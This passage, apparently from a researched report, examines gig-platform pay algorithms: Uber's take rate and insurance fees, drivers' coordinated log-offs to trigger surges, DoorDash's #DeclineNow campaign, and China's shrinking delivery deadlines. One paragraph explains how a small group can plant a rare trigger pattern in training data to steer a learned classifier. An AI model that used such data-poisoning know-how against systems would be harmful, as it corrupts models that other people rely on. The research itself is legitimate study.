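Much of the gap between 21% and 50% comes from the insurance and government fees that Uber leaves out of its share. Sherman includes them by comparing what the rider pays with what the driver gets. Suppose a rider pays $30, of which $14.40 goes to the driver, $6 to insurance, $3 to government fees and $6.60 to Uber's service fee. Uber can correctly say that it keeps 22% of the fare, while a critic can correctly say that 52% doesn't go to the driver.

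NELP's most striking example, in which a rider paid $72.75 and the driver received $24.82, has the same ambiguity. NELP describes all of the remaining 66% as Uber's cut, but some of it may have gone to taxes, tolls or airport fees.

Another test, by Consumer Reports, listed the government fees separately. Riders paid about $126 for six trips with Mohamed Drissi, a driver in Portland, Oregon. Drissi received $66, or 52%, and Uber took $58.41, or 46%. Uber objected that the experiment put volunteer riders and drivers in the same room. Drivers earn more when they travel further to the pickup, so eliminating that journey would lower their pay and raise Uber's take rate. This is a fair criticism of using the six trips to estimate Uber's national average.

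It is harder to tell whether the insurance charge pays for insurance. The charge appears on drivers' receipts as "estimated commercial auto insurance and operational expenses" and can come to nearly a fifth of the fare. Sherman examined 100 trips that another driver had made in the same Tesla along the same 60-mile route from Ithaca to Syracuse airport in New York State. Sellers (2026) reports in *Uber's insurance story has a $5.8 billion problem* that the charge on these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50.

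The fare and the driver's pay explained the differences in the insurance charge, while the day of the week, the time of day and the type of service did not. When the fare was $10 above average, the charge was about $3 higher. When the driver's pay was $10 below average, the charge was about $4.30 higher. Uber therefore recorded more insurance expense on trips where it had more money left after paying the driver.

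Causation could also run the other way, with higher insurance costs leading Uber to charge riders more or pay drivers less. But then the risk should depend on features of the trip, and the obvious ones had no measurable effect. Uber also lists weather as a cause of variation, and insurers' prices may change from month to month. Neither seems likely to make the same drive nearly four times as expensive to insure.

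Uber has conceded part of the point. Jalopnik quotes the company as saying that the amount "is not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs". A company can spread a real annual bill over its trips however it likes, including by charging more to the most profitable ones. Sherman's test therefore shows that the line on the receipt is a poor measure of what a given trip costs to insure, but not that Uber's total bill is inflated.

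Evidence about the total is mixed. Uber insures part of its own risk, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog found that its insurance reserves grew from $6.7 billion to $12.5 billion in two years. That growth could reflect money held back from drivers and riders, as critics argue, or an expectation of more or larger claims. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) reports that insurance expenses per trip fell by more than 5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In the year to the second quarter, Uber's average platform fee rose by 14%, to $5.30, while its median fare rose by 10%. Rising insurance costs cannot explain the recent fee increase, although a shift towards premium rides might. Gridwise also found that drivers' average gross pay per trip had reached a record $15.78, so drivers received some of the extra money.

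In the 20 poorest postcode areas of Chicago, insurance made up 18.3% of what customers paid, compared with 12.5% elsewhere, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026). Insurance costs per trip were 37.6% higher there, although the trips were of similar length. More accidents or claims in those areas could explain the difference, but so could the way Uber allocates its costs, and outsiders can't tell which from a receipt.

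### Tools that workers built

Most American drivers lack the right to their data that European drivers have, so they have to assemble records in other ways. FairFare, a project by academic researchers and labour organisers, pools trip data from drivers to estimate Uber's take rate. Binns and colleagues report that FairFare influenced a Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-75, which requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

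The Shipt Calculator, an earlier tool, did something similar for workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company that had replaced its pay formula. Workers shared their pay records and got back aggregate figures that none of them could have calculated alone. The figures showed that the new formula had raised some workers' pay and lowered others'. A worker who compared notes with only one or two colleagues might have concluded that the change was harmless or that it had cut everyone's pay.

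These tools share the Oxford audit's main weakness, which is that people who feel underpaid have more reason to contribute. Data requests produce files from the company's own systems, but they are slow and take a good deal of legal work. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators before it received a proper answer. The missing year of fares also shows how much these audits depend on the company, because Uber can change what a field contains without telling anyone outside.

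### The claim filed in Amsterdam

In September 2026 the dispute over Uber's pay system reached court in Amsterdam, in a claim on behalf of about 241,000 drivers. The case is about how software sets pay, unlike the Dutch fine, which concerned suspended and closed accounts. The central allegation is that Uber uses what it knows about individual drivers to decide how much to offer them.

The audits show only that a driver's share now varies widely from trip to trip and that pay no longer follows the fare. Both could happen without Uber knowing anything about the driver. The destination, the level of demand and the distance to the pickup could produce the same variation even if Uber would have offered any driver in that spot the same amount.

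There is some evidence that Uber intends to tailor offers to individual drivers. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. But this could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, rather than offering less money to drivers who rarely refuse.

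The prediction models also leave open whether pay depends on who is driving. Facts about the trip predicted pay no less well after 2023 than before, which suggests that pay did not come to depend heavily on the driver. However, most of the variation in pay comes from the length of the trip, so a system that paid one driver £18 and another £20 for the same job would barely change the R², even though the first driver would earn a tenth less.

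A direct test would compare offers for the same job. When Uber shows one trip to several drivers at once, as it does on Trip Radar, they could record their screens and check whether the amounts differ by more than their distances from the pickup would justify. With enough of these offers, researchers could also test whether drivers with high acceptance rates receive lower offers. Researchers could answer the question faster with Uber's internal records of offers, including those that drivers refused, but the court may have to decide whether the drivers can see them.

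## How drivers work around the system, alone and together

Drivers had learned a good deal about dispatch and pay before anyone pooled their records. They compared notes in airport car parks and online forums, and changed how they worked as a result. Most research on these tactics relies on interviews and forum posts.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, nearly all of them part-time, and read 128 forum posts for *Working with Machines* (2015). Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 items over nine months from five forums for Uber drivers and interviewed seven drivers for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople.net, according to a 2017 University of Warwick announcement.

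Studies like these can show what a tactic is and why drivers use it, but not how many do. Rosenblat and Stark warn that drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions than other drivers, or may have gone there because of a problem.

### What drivers do on their own

The simplest tactic is to refuse bad jobs. In 2015, Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to answer a request and could not see the fare or the destination. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver at most $3.20. The fare covered only the trip, not the drive to the rider. A driver who spent 15 minutes reaching the rider and three minutes on the trip would therefore make less than $11 an hour before fuel, even without counting the wait beforehand.

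Many drivers in Lee and colleagues' study refused distant pickups, but not always because of the pay. One had seen three other cars close to the rider, assumed the software had made a mistake, and turned the job down. Another drove 17 miles to a pickup because the request made sense with so few drivers out. Telling drivers why they received an odd request might therefore raise acceptance without raising pay.

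Drivers could lose their accounts for refusing too many trips. Uber wanted acceptance rates of 80% or 90%, and in San Francisco it wanted drivers to cancel no more than 5% of trips. The Warwick announcement reports that drivers found ways to trick the software into cancelling fares they did not want. A driver can also stall until the rider gives up and cancels. The cancellation is then recorded as the rider's, so the driver's cancellation rate, a proxy for reliability, stays low even though the rider has lost several minutes. Dispatch systems that predict cancellations from past trips, as those at Lyft and DiDi do, may then predict that riders will cancel the kind of trip that drivers were avoiding.

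Pooled rides gave drivers another reason to evade the software. UberPOOL put strangers heading the same way into one car, which served more riders with fewer cars but meant extra stops and detours for the driver. Some drivers accepted the first passenger and then logged off so that no second one could join. Others ignored pool requests. One wrote that the requests stopped coming after two or three days of ignoring them, and joked about the supposed punishment.

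Most of the drivers in the Warwick study also worked for rivals such as Lyft, Juno and Gett, and took whichever trip came first. This practice, called multi-homing, is a sensible response to unpaid standby time. But a platform's count of idle drivers then includes some who are about to take a rival's trip, so a dispatch plan that relies on them may fail.

Drivers also switched off the app to control where they worked. Lee and colleagues interviewed some who did this on the way back from a long trip and others who did it to avoid neighbourhoods they thought dangerous. Some avoided drunk passengers by staying away from bars and waiting in residential areas for people who were still on their way out. A dispatch score based on an average driver's future earnings leaves out these preferences. When drivers act on them, riders in the avoided areas wait longer. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that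 hiding destinations can prevent some discrimination of this kind.

Some food couriers in China turned off order assignment when they had too many orders. One courier in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) described receiving up to 12 at once. Couriers said the system assigned orders by closeness, but 12 orders may be more than one person can comfortably deliver even when they are all close together.

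Some workarounds help the platform. *Seeing like a driver*, a study by Qadri and D'Ignazio that Binns and colleagues cite, describes how drivers in Jakarta repair and reinforce the platform's picture of the city as well as resist it. For example, a driver can save a trip by phoning the rider to correct a misplaced pickup point.

### Logging off together

A single driver who refuses a job doesn't change the price of the next one, but a large enough group can. In May 2019, the Washington television station WJLA described drivers doing this at Reagan National Airport in its report *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*. Between 120 and 150 drivers would gather in the waiting lot for the evening rush. Several times a night, they turned off their apps for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage and raised the price, and the drivers came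 back online to accept rides at the higher price.

*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes a driver who told WJLA that the group knew when planes landed and logged off five minutes before. Surges reached "$10, $12, sometimes $19", the driver said. The drivers said that Uber was taking 35% to 40% of fares and that they could not cover their expenses. Lyft replied that its drivers made $20 an hour on average and that those who manipulated prices could lose their accounts.

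An agreement to log off together and trigger a surge is hard to sustain because each driver has a reason to break it. For example, if ten drivers are online and six riders want trips that pay $15 each, each driver has a six in ten chance of a trip and earns $9 on average. If all ten log off until a surge adds $12 per trip, one rider gives up, and the remaining five trips at $27 pay each driver $13.50 on average. But a driver who stays online while the other nine log off is sure of a trip worth at least $15.

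| One driver's expected pay | The other nine log off | The other nine stay online |
|---|---|---|
| Driver logs off | $13.50 | $0 |
| Driver stays online | $15 | $9 |

Each driver earns more by staying online, whatever the others do, so without trust or some way to punish cheats, all ten stay online and make $9. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Drivers in an airport lot have some advantages in escaping it, because they can see one another's phones and may meet again the next night.

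If the scheme succeeds, the ten drivers together earn $135 instead of $90. Assuming for simplicity that drivers keep the whole fare, riders pay $45 more in total for one fewer trip.

### When withholding cars pays

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, work out when drivers can do without trust. Their simplest game has two drivers and an average of D customers, where D lies between 1 and 2. With S drivers online, the fare is

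base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) / D

when customers outnumber online drivers, and the base fare otherwise.

If both drivers stay online, each gets a customer with probability D/2 at the base fare. If one logs off, the fare rises somewhat. The driver who stayed is sure of a customer at that fare, and the other comes back online for the remaining demand, D − 1 customers on average. If both log off, the fare rises by the full surge, and both return quickly enough to share the customers before the software lowers the fare again.

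The table applies these rules to a base fare of $10 and a maximum surge of $5, assuming customers will pay any resulting price.

| Average customers | Both stay online | Log off alone | Stay online alone | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $7.13 | $11.88 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $9.78 | $12.22 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, the drivers are in the same position as the ten at the airport, and both stay online. With 1.8, there will probably be a second customer left to serve, so each driver does better by logging off whatever the other does, and they need no agreement. With 1.6, each does best by copying the other. Both staying online and both logging off are stable, and which one happens depends on whether the drivers trust each other.

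Withholding is riskier when high fares put customers off. Suppose every extra dollar deters 3% of them. With 1.8 customers, a driver who logs off alone now makes $8.31, less than the $9 from staying online. Two who log off together make about $11.50 each, but either could make $12.22 by staying online while the other logs off, so the drivers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

The same reasoning leads Schröder and colleagues to doubt that capping surge prices would stop log-offs, though Uber responded to the reports from Reagan with a cap. In an example with two customers on average, the same 3% response and a maximum surge of $20, a driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $20 but loses so many customers that the expected payoff is $8, compared with $10 for staying online. Capping the surge at $5 makes logging off profitable, because the fare rises only to $12.50, few customers leave,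 and the expected payoff is $10.63. Schröder and colleagues suggest giving passengers alternatives instead, such as better public transport in the evening, so that they are less willing to pay a surge.

### How common are log-offs?

Outsiders cannot see which drivers are online, so Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of log-offs in prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019 they recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Sixty-three routes started at airports and the rest at convention centres, railway stations and other places in cities. The researchers requested a price for each route every 2 to 30 seconds over three to seven days.

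They first calculated the ordinary fare from Uber's fixed fees and its rates per mile and minute, then subtracted it from the total fare to find the surge. Next, they divided the total fare by the ordinary fare and measured how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next. Traffic changes fares slowly and slightly, whereas surges cause large, sudden jumps. They used a statistical model to separate the two kinds of change and estimate how frequent and how large the jumps were at each place.

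Schröder and colleagues looked elsewhere for the price pattern seen at Reagan National Airport, where drivers had admitted to logging off. Prices at the airport jumped repeatedly in the evening, although traffic was steady. Using the number of seats on arriving planes as a measure of demand, they found no apparent link between arrivals and surges from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. They found similar price patterns at several other locations, including some in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

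The number of places where drivers logged off together is therefore unknown. The study examined 137 places and identified several as suspicious, but *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites it as documenting shortages at 137 locations. Even for the suspicious places, Schröder and colleagues say that their results do not prove that drivers caused every surge. A crowd leaving a station can also make prices jump. So can the pricing software, because switching between one high price and one low price can produce cycles in the number of drivers without any coordination. The comparison with plane arrivals helps to rule out changes in demand at Reagan, but most of the other suspicious places the paper highlights are not airports.

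Uber told ABC News that coordinated logging off was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards against it. Zalmanson, who had found drivers coordinating online in 2016 and 2017, told Youn that only Uber could detect it with near certainty. A forum post urging drivers to stay logged off until the surge does not show whether anyone did. Uber's records would show whether many drivers in one place had gone offline within a minute of each other and returned together.

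The evidence is also old, dating from June 2019, when a surge on the rider's screen usually meant more money for the driver. Under upfront pricing, the platform could raise fares during an apparent shortage without raising drivers' pay by as much. Drivers would then have less reason to log off, but they could still try to push up the offers they see.

### Bonuses, freezes and price floors

Tripathy, Bai and Heese (2023), in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, find that log-offs are most likely where customers are moderately sensitive to waiting. They also find that the platform sometimes gains from these log-offs, because it earns more at surge prices if riders keep requesting trips. When it does, the platform has little financial reason to stop the practice, even if its rules forbid it.

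Where log-offs do hurt the platform, Tripathy and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is a bonus that makes staying online at least as profitable as logging off. In the example with ten drivers, the platform would have to add $7.50 to each of the six trips, or $45 in total, to match what a successful log-off pays. The second is a freeze, which stops drivers who log off from returning for a set time. If the freeze lasts 15 minutes and riders give up after five, nobody who logged off can collect the $27. They show that a freeze of the right length can end collusion at no direct cost to the platform.

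A freeze would burden drivers instead. A driver who logs off to use a toilet or leave a dangerous street would lose the same 15 minutes as one manipulating the price. A freeze would also not stop every kind of coordination. Zalmanson described drivers creating surges by staying out of an area, which they can do with the app on.

*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) suggests that drivers can lose from a log-off they all have reason to join. In the model, riders and drivers arrive in a district at steady rates, and the platform can change the price only gradually. Drivers go offline when the price falls below one threshold and return when it passes a higher one. Drivers keep arriving while the price climbs, so a large crowd comes online at the peak. The platform then cuts the price to use up the surplus of drivers, and many of them wait longer and take trips for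 less than the steady price.

In Yu and colleagues' main example, scaled so that the rider willing to pay most would pay $50 on top of the driver's basic costs, a price of $40 maximises total welfare. If drivers log off at $15 and return at $45, their average gain per trip, after the cost of waiting, falls from about $37 to $8. Riders' average gain rises from $5 to about $12, because those who get a car usually pay less. In the model, riders who find no car leave. Yu and colleagues note that riders who chose to wait would fare worse.

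The cycle lasts because no driver gains by breaking it alone. A driver who returned early would be the only car in the district and face very long pickups, while one who logged off early, as the price fell, would wait too long for the next peak. Yu and colleagues prove that drivers as a group lose under any stable cycle of this kind if the market is dense enough that pickups are short and demand meets a mild mathematical condition.

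Schröder's drivers gain and Yu's lose mainly because Schröder's can secure a trip sooner after coming back online. Both drivers in Schröder's two-driver game get a trip before the price drops, whereas in Yu's price-cycle model the platform is already cutting the price while most drivers are still waiting. WJLA's report that drivers could lock in the higher fare makes Schröder's assumption more plausible for Reagan, but 150 drivers cannot all get a trip in the first minute. The airport drivers may have been judging the tactic by its best-paid trips.

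In this model, a minimum price solves the problem. If prices rise and fall at the same speed, a minimum set at the price where rider demand would be double its steady rate is enough. In the example, any minimum between $30 and $40 works. Making prices rise more slowly would also help, since drivers gain nothing by waiting if the price climbs by less than their time is worth. But for a driver whose time is worth $20 an hour, the price would have to rise by less than 33 cents a minute, which Yu and colleagues consider too slow for a platform that has to respond to real changes in demand.

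### The $7 rule on DoorDash

Delivery couriers have tried to raise their pay by staying online but refusing jobs together. In October 2019, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two couriers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when one courier declined an order on DoorDash, the largest American food delivery platform, the app offered it to another for slightly more. They urged members to decline any order paying under $7. The lowest offers were then $3, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), which put the group's membership at 40,000.

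A courier who declines an order raises the pay only for whoever gets it next, so the campaign depends on others doing the same. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one moderator claimed to have suspended hundreds. Amy Lee, a courier near Dallas who runs a website about gig work, objected to the bullying and argued that a single minimum made little sense across cities with different living costs. Veena Dubal, a law professor, told Bloomberg News that the shaming might contribute to any success the group had, because collective action is hard to sustain without some penalty for people who don't go along.

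VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* also reports an informal test that Lee published. Couriers who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour and 68 cents a mile, while those who declined selectively made $21.15 an hour and $1.26 a mile. That works out to 17 or 18 miles an hour for both groups. After running costs, which the campaign put at 57.5 cents a mile, the first group kept about $2 an hour and the second about $11.50.

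The difference is large, but it does not show that the campaign raised pay. Each group worked for only about nine hours. Drivers who pick the best orders will earn more per mile even if their refusals never change an offer, and the orders they reject go to someone else. Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the campaign's overall effect on pay.

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, built a model to find out when declining together should work. One order arrives each minute and goes to a random idle courier. Each refusal adds 25 cents and sends it to another random draw, which can pick the same courier again. Members of the group refuse anything under $7, and everyone else accepts at once. An order that starts at $4 needs 12 refusals to reach $7, so a member gets it only if the draw picks members 13 times in a row:

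chance that a member gets the order = q¹³,

where q is the share of idle couriers who belong to the group. If half of them do, the chance is about one in 8,000. If nine in ten do, it is 25%. In the second case non-members take the other 75% of orders, at an average of about $5.14, because members have already pushed up the price by refusing.

The result depends on whether there are too many couriers. Each delivery takes 30 minutes in the model, so 30 couriers can handle one order a minute. With 30 or fewer, a courier who finishes a job is the only one free when the next order appears. A member can therefore keep refusing the order until the pay reaches $7 without losing it to another courier. At two orders an hour and $3.60 in running costs per order, members keep $6.80 an hour and non-members keep 80 cents.

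With more than 30 couriers, non-members start to benefit from refusals they did not make. If the surplus of couriers is large or the group is small, non-members earn more than members, who then have a reason to quit. Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts to reduce the surplus, but this leaves fewer of them online at any time to refuse orders. Oversupply is common on gig platforms, and DoorDash can add to it. Dubal pointed out that the company offers bonuses to new couriers, who know nothing about the campaign.

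Sigg and colleagues also prove that declining raises average earnings across all couriers, whatever the size of the group. This follows largely from their assumptions that refusals take no time, customers never cancel, and the platform never changes its rule. In practice, a refusal delays the customer's meal. Sigg and colleagues cite James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, who refused one Deliveroo job for 90 minutes in 2023 and watched the offer rise by 52%, from £6.04 to £9.20.

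DoorDash changed its app to show couriers only part of a large tip in advance. It told NPR that many couriers would otherwise keep declining orders without large tips, according to WHYY's *Why DoorDash drivers went on strike*. It also offered "Top Dasher" status to couriers who accepted at least 70% of orders, with benefits such as access at times when the app limited the number of couriers. Some members of the group responded by running an old version of the app, which revealed the hidden tips, on cheap Android phones.

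### Collective action against systems that learn

DoorDash's couriers believed that a fixed rule raised the offer by a set amount after each refusal. When software instead learns from its users' behaviour, a group can try to change what it learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) show in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* that very small groups can greatly influence such a system.

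Their experiments used a program that reads CVs and suggests suitable careers. Members of the group insert an unusual pattern of characters into their CVs and attach the same career label to all of them. The program learns to connect the pattern with that label, and later applies it to any CV that contains the pattern. For a program that fits its training data perfectly, the success rate is at least

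1 − ((1 − α) / α) × p × Δ,

where α is the group's share of the data and p is how often the pattern occurs by chance in everyone else's. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the other data favour a different label. If the group supplies 0.25% of the CVs and one in 10,000 others contains the pattern by accident, the success rate is at least 96%. A rare pattern matters more than a large group.

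Members also have to follow the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. These mistakes sometimes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group supplying 0.25% of the data, with 10% of members making mistakes, did better than one twice its size with 40% making mistakes. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) finds that when two separate groups act, some combinations of strategies defeat the aims of both.

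None of this work tests a dispatch system, and drivers have less control over their data than people writing CVs. They cannot, for example, add a secret pattern to a trip. Sigg and colleagues expect collective action to achieve less against fixed rules, because a group has less to influence. But newer dispatch systems learn from completed trips and refusals. If enough drivers refused trips to one suburb for a month, such a system might learn to expect refusals there and route those trips differently, even after the campaign ended. It would have no obvious way to distinguish a protest from a change in drivers' preferences.

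### Price-fixing or bargaining

To riders, a log-off looks like price-fixing, because independent sellers agree to withhold their services until the price goes up. Passengers landing late at night may have few alternatives. In the example with ten drivers, five riders pay $12 more and one goes without. The software shows a shortage that does not exist, and Lyft treats the practice as fraud.

Drivers describe the same behaviour as their only way to bargain. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, told Youn that drivers were working together within the companies' terms because the companies had not answered their demand for a living wage. Rosenblat and Stark report that Uber's American contract at the time let drivers negotiate a lower fare with a passenger but not a higher one. Employees who strike also withhold their work together to raise their pay. The law protects them in many countries,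 but it may treat the same agreement among independent contractors as a cartel. The drivers' legal position therefore depends partly on whether they count as employees, and the platforms have long disputed that they do.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they fit some tactics better than others. Logging off at an airport takes money from riders and may even increase the platform's income, so it puts little pressure on the company that sets the rates. But when a courier declines a $3 order, the customer has already paid, so any increase in the offer comes out of the platform's share, at least until it raises its prices. The customer waits longer, but the dispute is mainly between the courier and the company.

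Platforms could also learn what drivers object to without waiting for them to coordinate. When Levy declined a Chick-fil-A order that paid $3.50 including the tip, the app asked for a reason from a list that did not include low pay.

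## Delivery deadlines in China: a case of feedback between couriers and algorithm

Couriers can also unintentionally change what a platform's software learns. In China, couriers who hurried to avoid late penalties left records of fast deliveries, and the platforms used past deliveries to estimate how long the next ones should take. Meituan and Ele.me (now Taobao Flash Sale) dominated the market. More than 440 million people a month used takeaway apps in 2018, according to *Hunger for profit* (Chan, 2021).

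*外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"; Lai, 2020) is the best-known account, a nearly six-month investigation for the magazine Renwu (People). It draws on interviews with station managers, police officers, sociologists and about 30 couriers, who appear under pseudonyms.

### How the time allowance shrank

Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

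Couriers lost money when they delivered late. Those who signed up through the app and chose their own jobs lost half the delivery fee if they were even a second late. Full-time couriers worked for local stations and had punctuality targets. One in Hunan said that Meituan deducted 0.1 yuan from every order if fewer than 98% arrived on time, and 0.2 yuan if fewer than 97% did. When more than 3% of a station's orders were late, its pay per order usually fell, so the manager's income also depended on speed.

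Couriers could do little about slow kitchens and crowded lifts, so they made up time on the road. One courier in Shanghai rode against traffic on almost every order and reckoned this saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders a day if he obeyed traffic laws. Ping Sun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had met nearly a hundred couriers over four years, calls this behaviour an "inverse algorithm", a way of working that the system's demands force on couriers.

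Sun also told Renwu how the feedback works. When couriers ride faster, they add more "short-duration data" to the records that train the software. The software then sets shorter delivery times, and couriers have to ride even faster.

### The loop in numbers

In an invented example, a platform allows 40 minutes for a delivery, and couriers aim to finish 10% early in case something goes wrong. The platform then sets the next allowance at the average delivery time it observed.

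| Round | Allowance | Average delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 2 | 36 minutes | 32.4 minutes |
| 3 | 32.4 minutes | 29.2 minutes |
| 4 | 29.2 minutes | 26.2 minutes |

After n updates, the allowance is 40 × 0.9ⁿ minutes. Nobody at the company has to decide that couriers should ride faster. At each update, an engineer would see that most orders arrive early and conclude that the allowance is too generous, even though couriers are hurrying because of it.

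Left alone, the loop would stop when couriers could no longer finish early even by taking risks. The allowance would then reflect the fastest pace they could sustain, which may be far from safe. The platform could stop the loop sooner by adding four minutes to the observed average at every update, which would keep the allowance at 40. It could also drop the penalty, so that couriers would have less reason to finish early and their times would depend less on the allowance.

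It could also set a minimum based on lawful riding and realistic waits. China has limited electric scooters to 25 kilometres an hour since 2019, but the couriers Renwu met typically had scooters that could do about 40. A 3-kilometre trip takes 7.2 minutes at the legal limit and 4.5 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, so allowing for the legal speed would add less than three minutes. Stopping at red lights and taking legal routes would add more time.

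There is good evidence that Meituan's forecasts depend on what couriers do. *MRGRP* (2025) describes a system that Meituan trained on 10 million real courier routes, and whose predictions reduced the average error in arrival-time estimates by about 15%. A system like this counts as accurate when its predictions match what couriers do, including anything they do to avoid a penalty. *STTM* (2024) cites similar work on delivery times at Ele.me.

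The evidence that feedback caused the shorter deadlines is weaker. Neither paper shows how a forecast becomes a deadline. Jin recalled three notices from Meituan to speed up, and cuts of 15 and 7 minutes look more like management decisions than gradual drift. Better dispatch could also have shortened deliveries without anyone riding faster. Sun's account is plausible, but only the companies' records could show how much of the change it explains.

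### What the records left out

A courier who knows the quickest way through an office block and one who runs three red lights can both deliver in 26 minutes. Their delivery times don't show who was skilful and who was dangerous. If the platform sets deadlines by averaging such times, a careful courier gets a deadline that others met by breaking the law.

Some recorded times were also false. Couriers waiting for a lift sometimes marked an order as delivered before they reached the customer, despite risking a 500-yuan fine if the customer complained. An order recorded at 30 minutes might have taken 40. Ele.me reduced the need to mark orders early by letting couriers log their arrival at the building.

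Slow restaurants caused a different problem. A Meituan algorithm expert acknowledged that even records of completed orders rarely show how long the food took to prepare. One courier watched a restaurant simmer a soup for 40 minutes after he had arrived to collect it. Couriers interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* could report a slow restaurant and get more time for that order, but not for the other orders they were carrying.

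Bad maps could make deadlines too short even without any feedback from couriers. Meituan's navigation sent one courier nearly 2 kilometres against the traffic. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for less than a week found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based the delivery time on the shortest route.

In a 2017 article on its dispatch system, Meituan's technical team named efficiency, experience and cost as the platform's core measures. A courier's injury would affect these measures mainly by delaying or cancelling an order, and a pedestrian's injury might not affect them at all. In February 2018, an Ele.me courier who was speeding to save time hit a doctor who had founded the emergency departments of two Shanghai hospitals. The doctor died a month later. In another case, a Meituan courier broke a pedestrian's leg on his first day at work, before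 his station had bought him insurance. The station at first offered only to help persuade the courier to pay the medical bills in instalments.

### Accidents and the pressure to hurry

Police figures show that a food courier was killed or injured in Shanghai every 2.5 days on average in the first half of 2017. Over seven months of 2018, police in Chengdu recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by couriers and 196 accidents, in which 155 people were killed or injured. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents, 9 deaths and 134 injuries in Shanghai in 2017, a count that also includes parcel deliveries.

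None of these figures is a rate per delivery. The industry was growing quickly, so accidents could have increased even if each trip stayed equally safe. Sun told Renwu that shorter delivery times were certainly the most important reason for the rise. Striking couriers had made the same connection earlier, according to The Nation's *China’s Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*.

Academic surveys support part of this explanation. *Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses questionnaires from Xi'an to link limited delivery times to stress, traffic violations and crashes. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 sources. In one of them, a survey in Hangzhou, couriers took risks mainly because of income pressure and deadlines, even though they thought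 a crash was likely. Most of the studies in the review surveyed couriers only once, so they cannot show whether the same couriers rode more dangerously after their deadlines became shorter.

Early safety measures did not change the deadlines and put more demands on couriers. Meituan's app made couriers stop at random moments to watch safety videos, and a bicycle hit one courier while he was watching at the roadside. In Shanghai's Pudong district, police gave each courier 36 points and deducted 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against the traffic. A courier running late could obey the traffic rules and lose half a fee immediately, or break them and risk losing a few points if an officer or camera was there. Lai reports that the scheme had little effect.

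### Eight more minutes

Both companies responded within about a day of the investigation's publication in September 2020. Ele.me let customers offer an extra five or ten minutes. According to Chuang (2020), the group that translated the investigation into English, critics saw this as passing the company's responsibility on to customers. Ele.me also promised not to punish couriers with good records for late deliveries, Sixth Tone reported. Meituan announced an eight-minute buffer and said it would extend deadlines or halt orders in bad weather.

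Whether the extra eight minutes would last depends on how the platform calculated later allowances. In the invented example, adding eight minutes once raises the allowance from 29.2 minutes to 37.2. If couriers still finish 10% early and the platform keeps resetting the allowance to their average time, it falls to 33.4, then 30.1, then 27.1, which is lower than before the addition. Adding eight minutes at every update would prevent this decline.

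Customers had adapted to faster deliveries too. One in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his salad. After deliveries had settled at 26 minutes, he phoned a courier five times when an order took more than 30. If only one company lengthened its deadlines, it could lose customers like him to its rival.

In 2021 the Chinese government told platforms not to use the strictest algorithm as the standard for assessing couriers. This rules out a deadline that only the fastest couriers can meet, but it would not necessarily end the feedback, because the allowance in the invented example is based on the average courier and still shrinks. *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a report by the Hong Kong labour group China Labour Bulletin, described official regulation since 2021 as late and the companies' response as passive.

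### From fines to points

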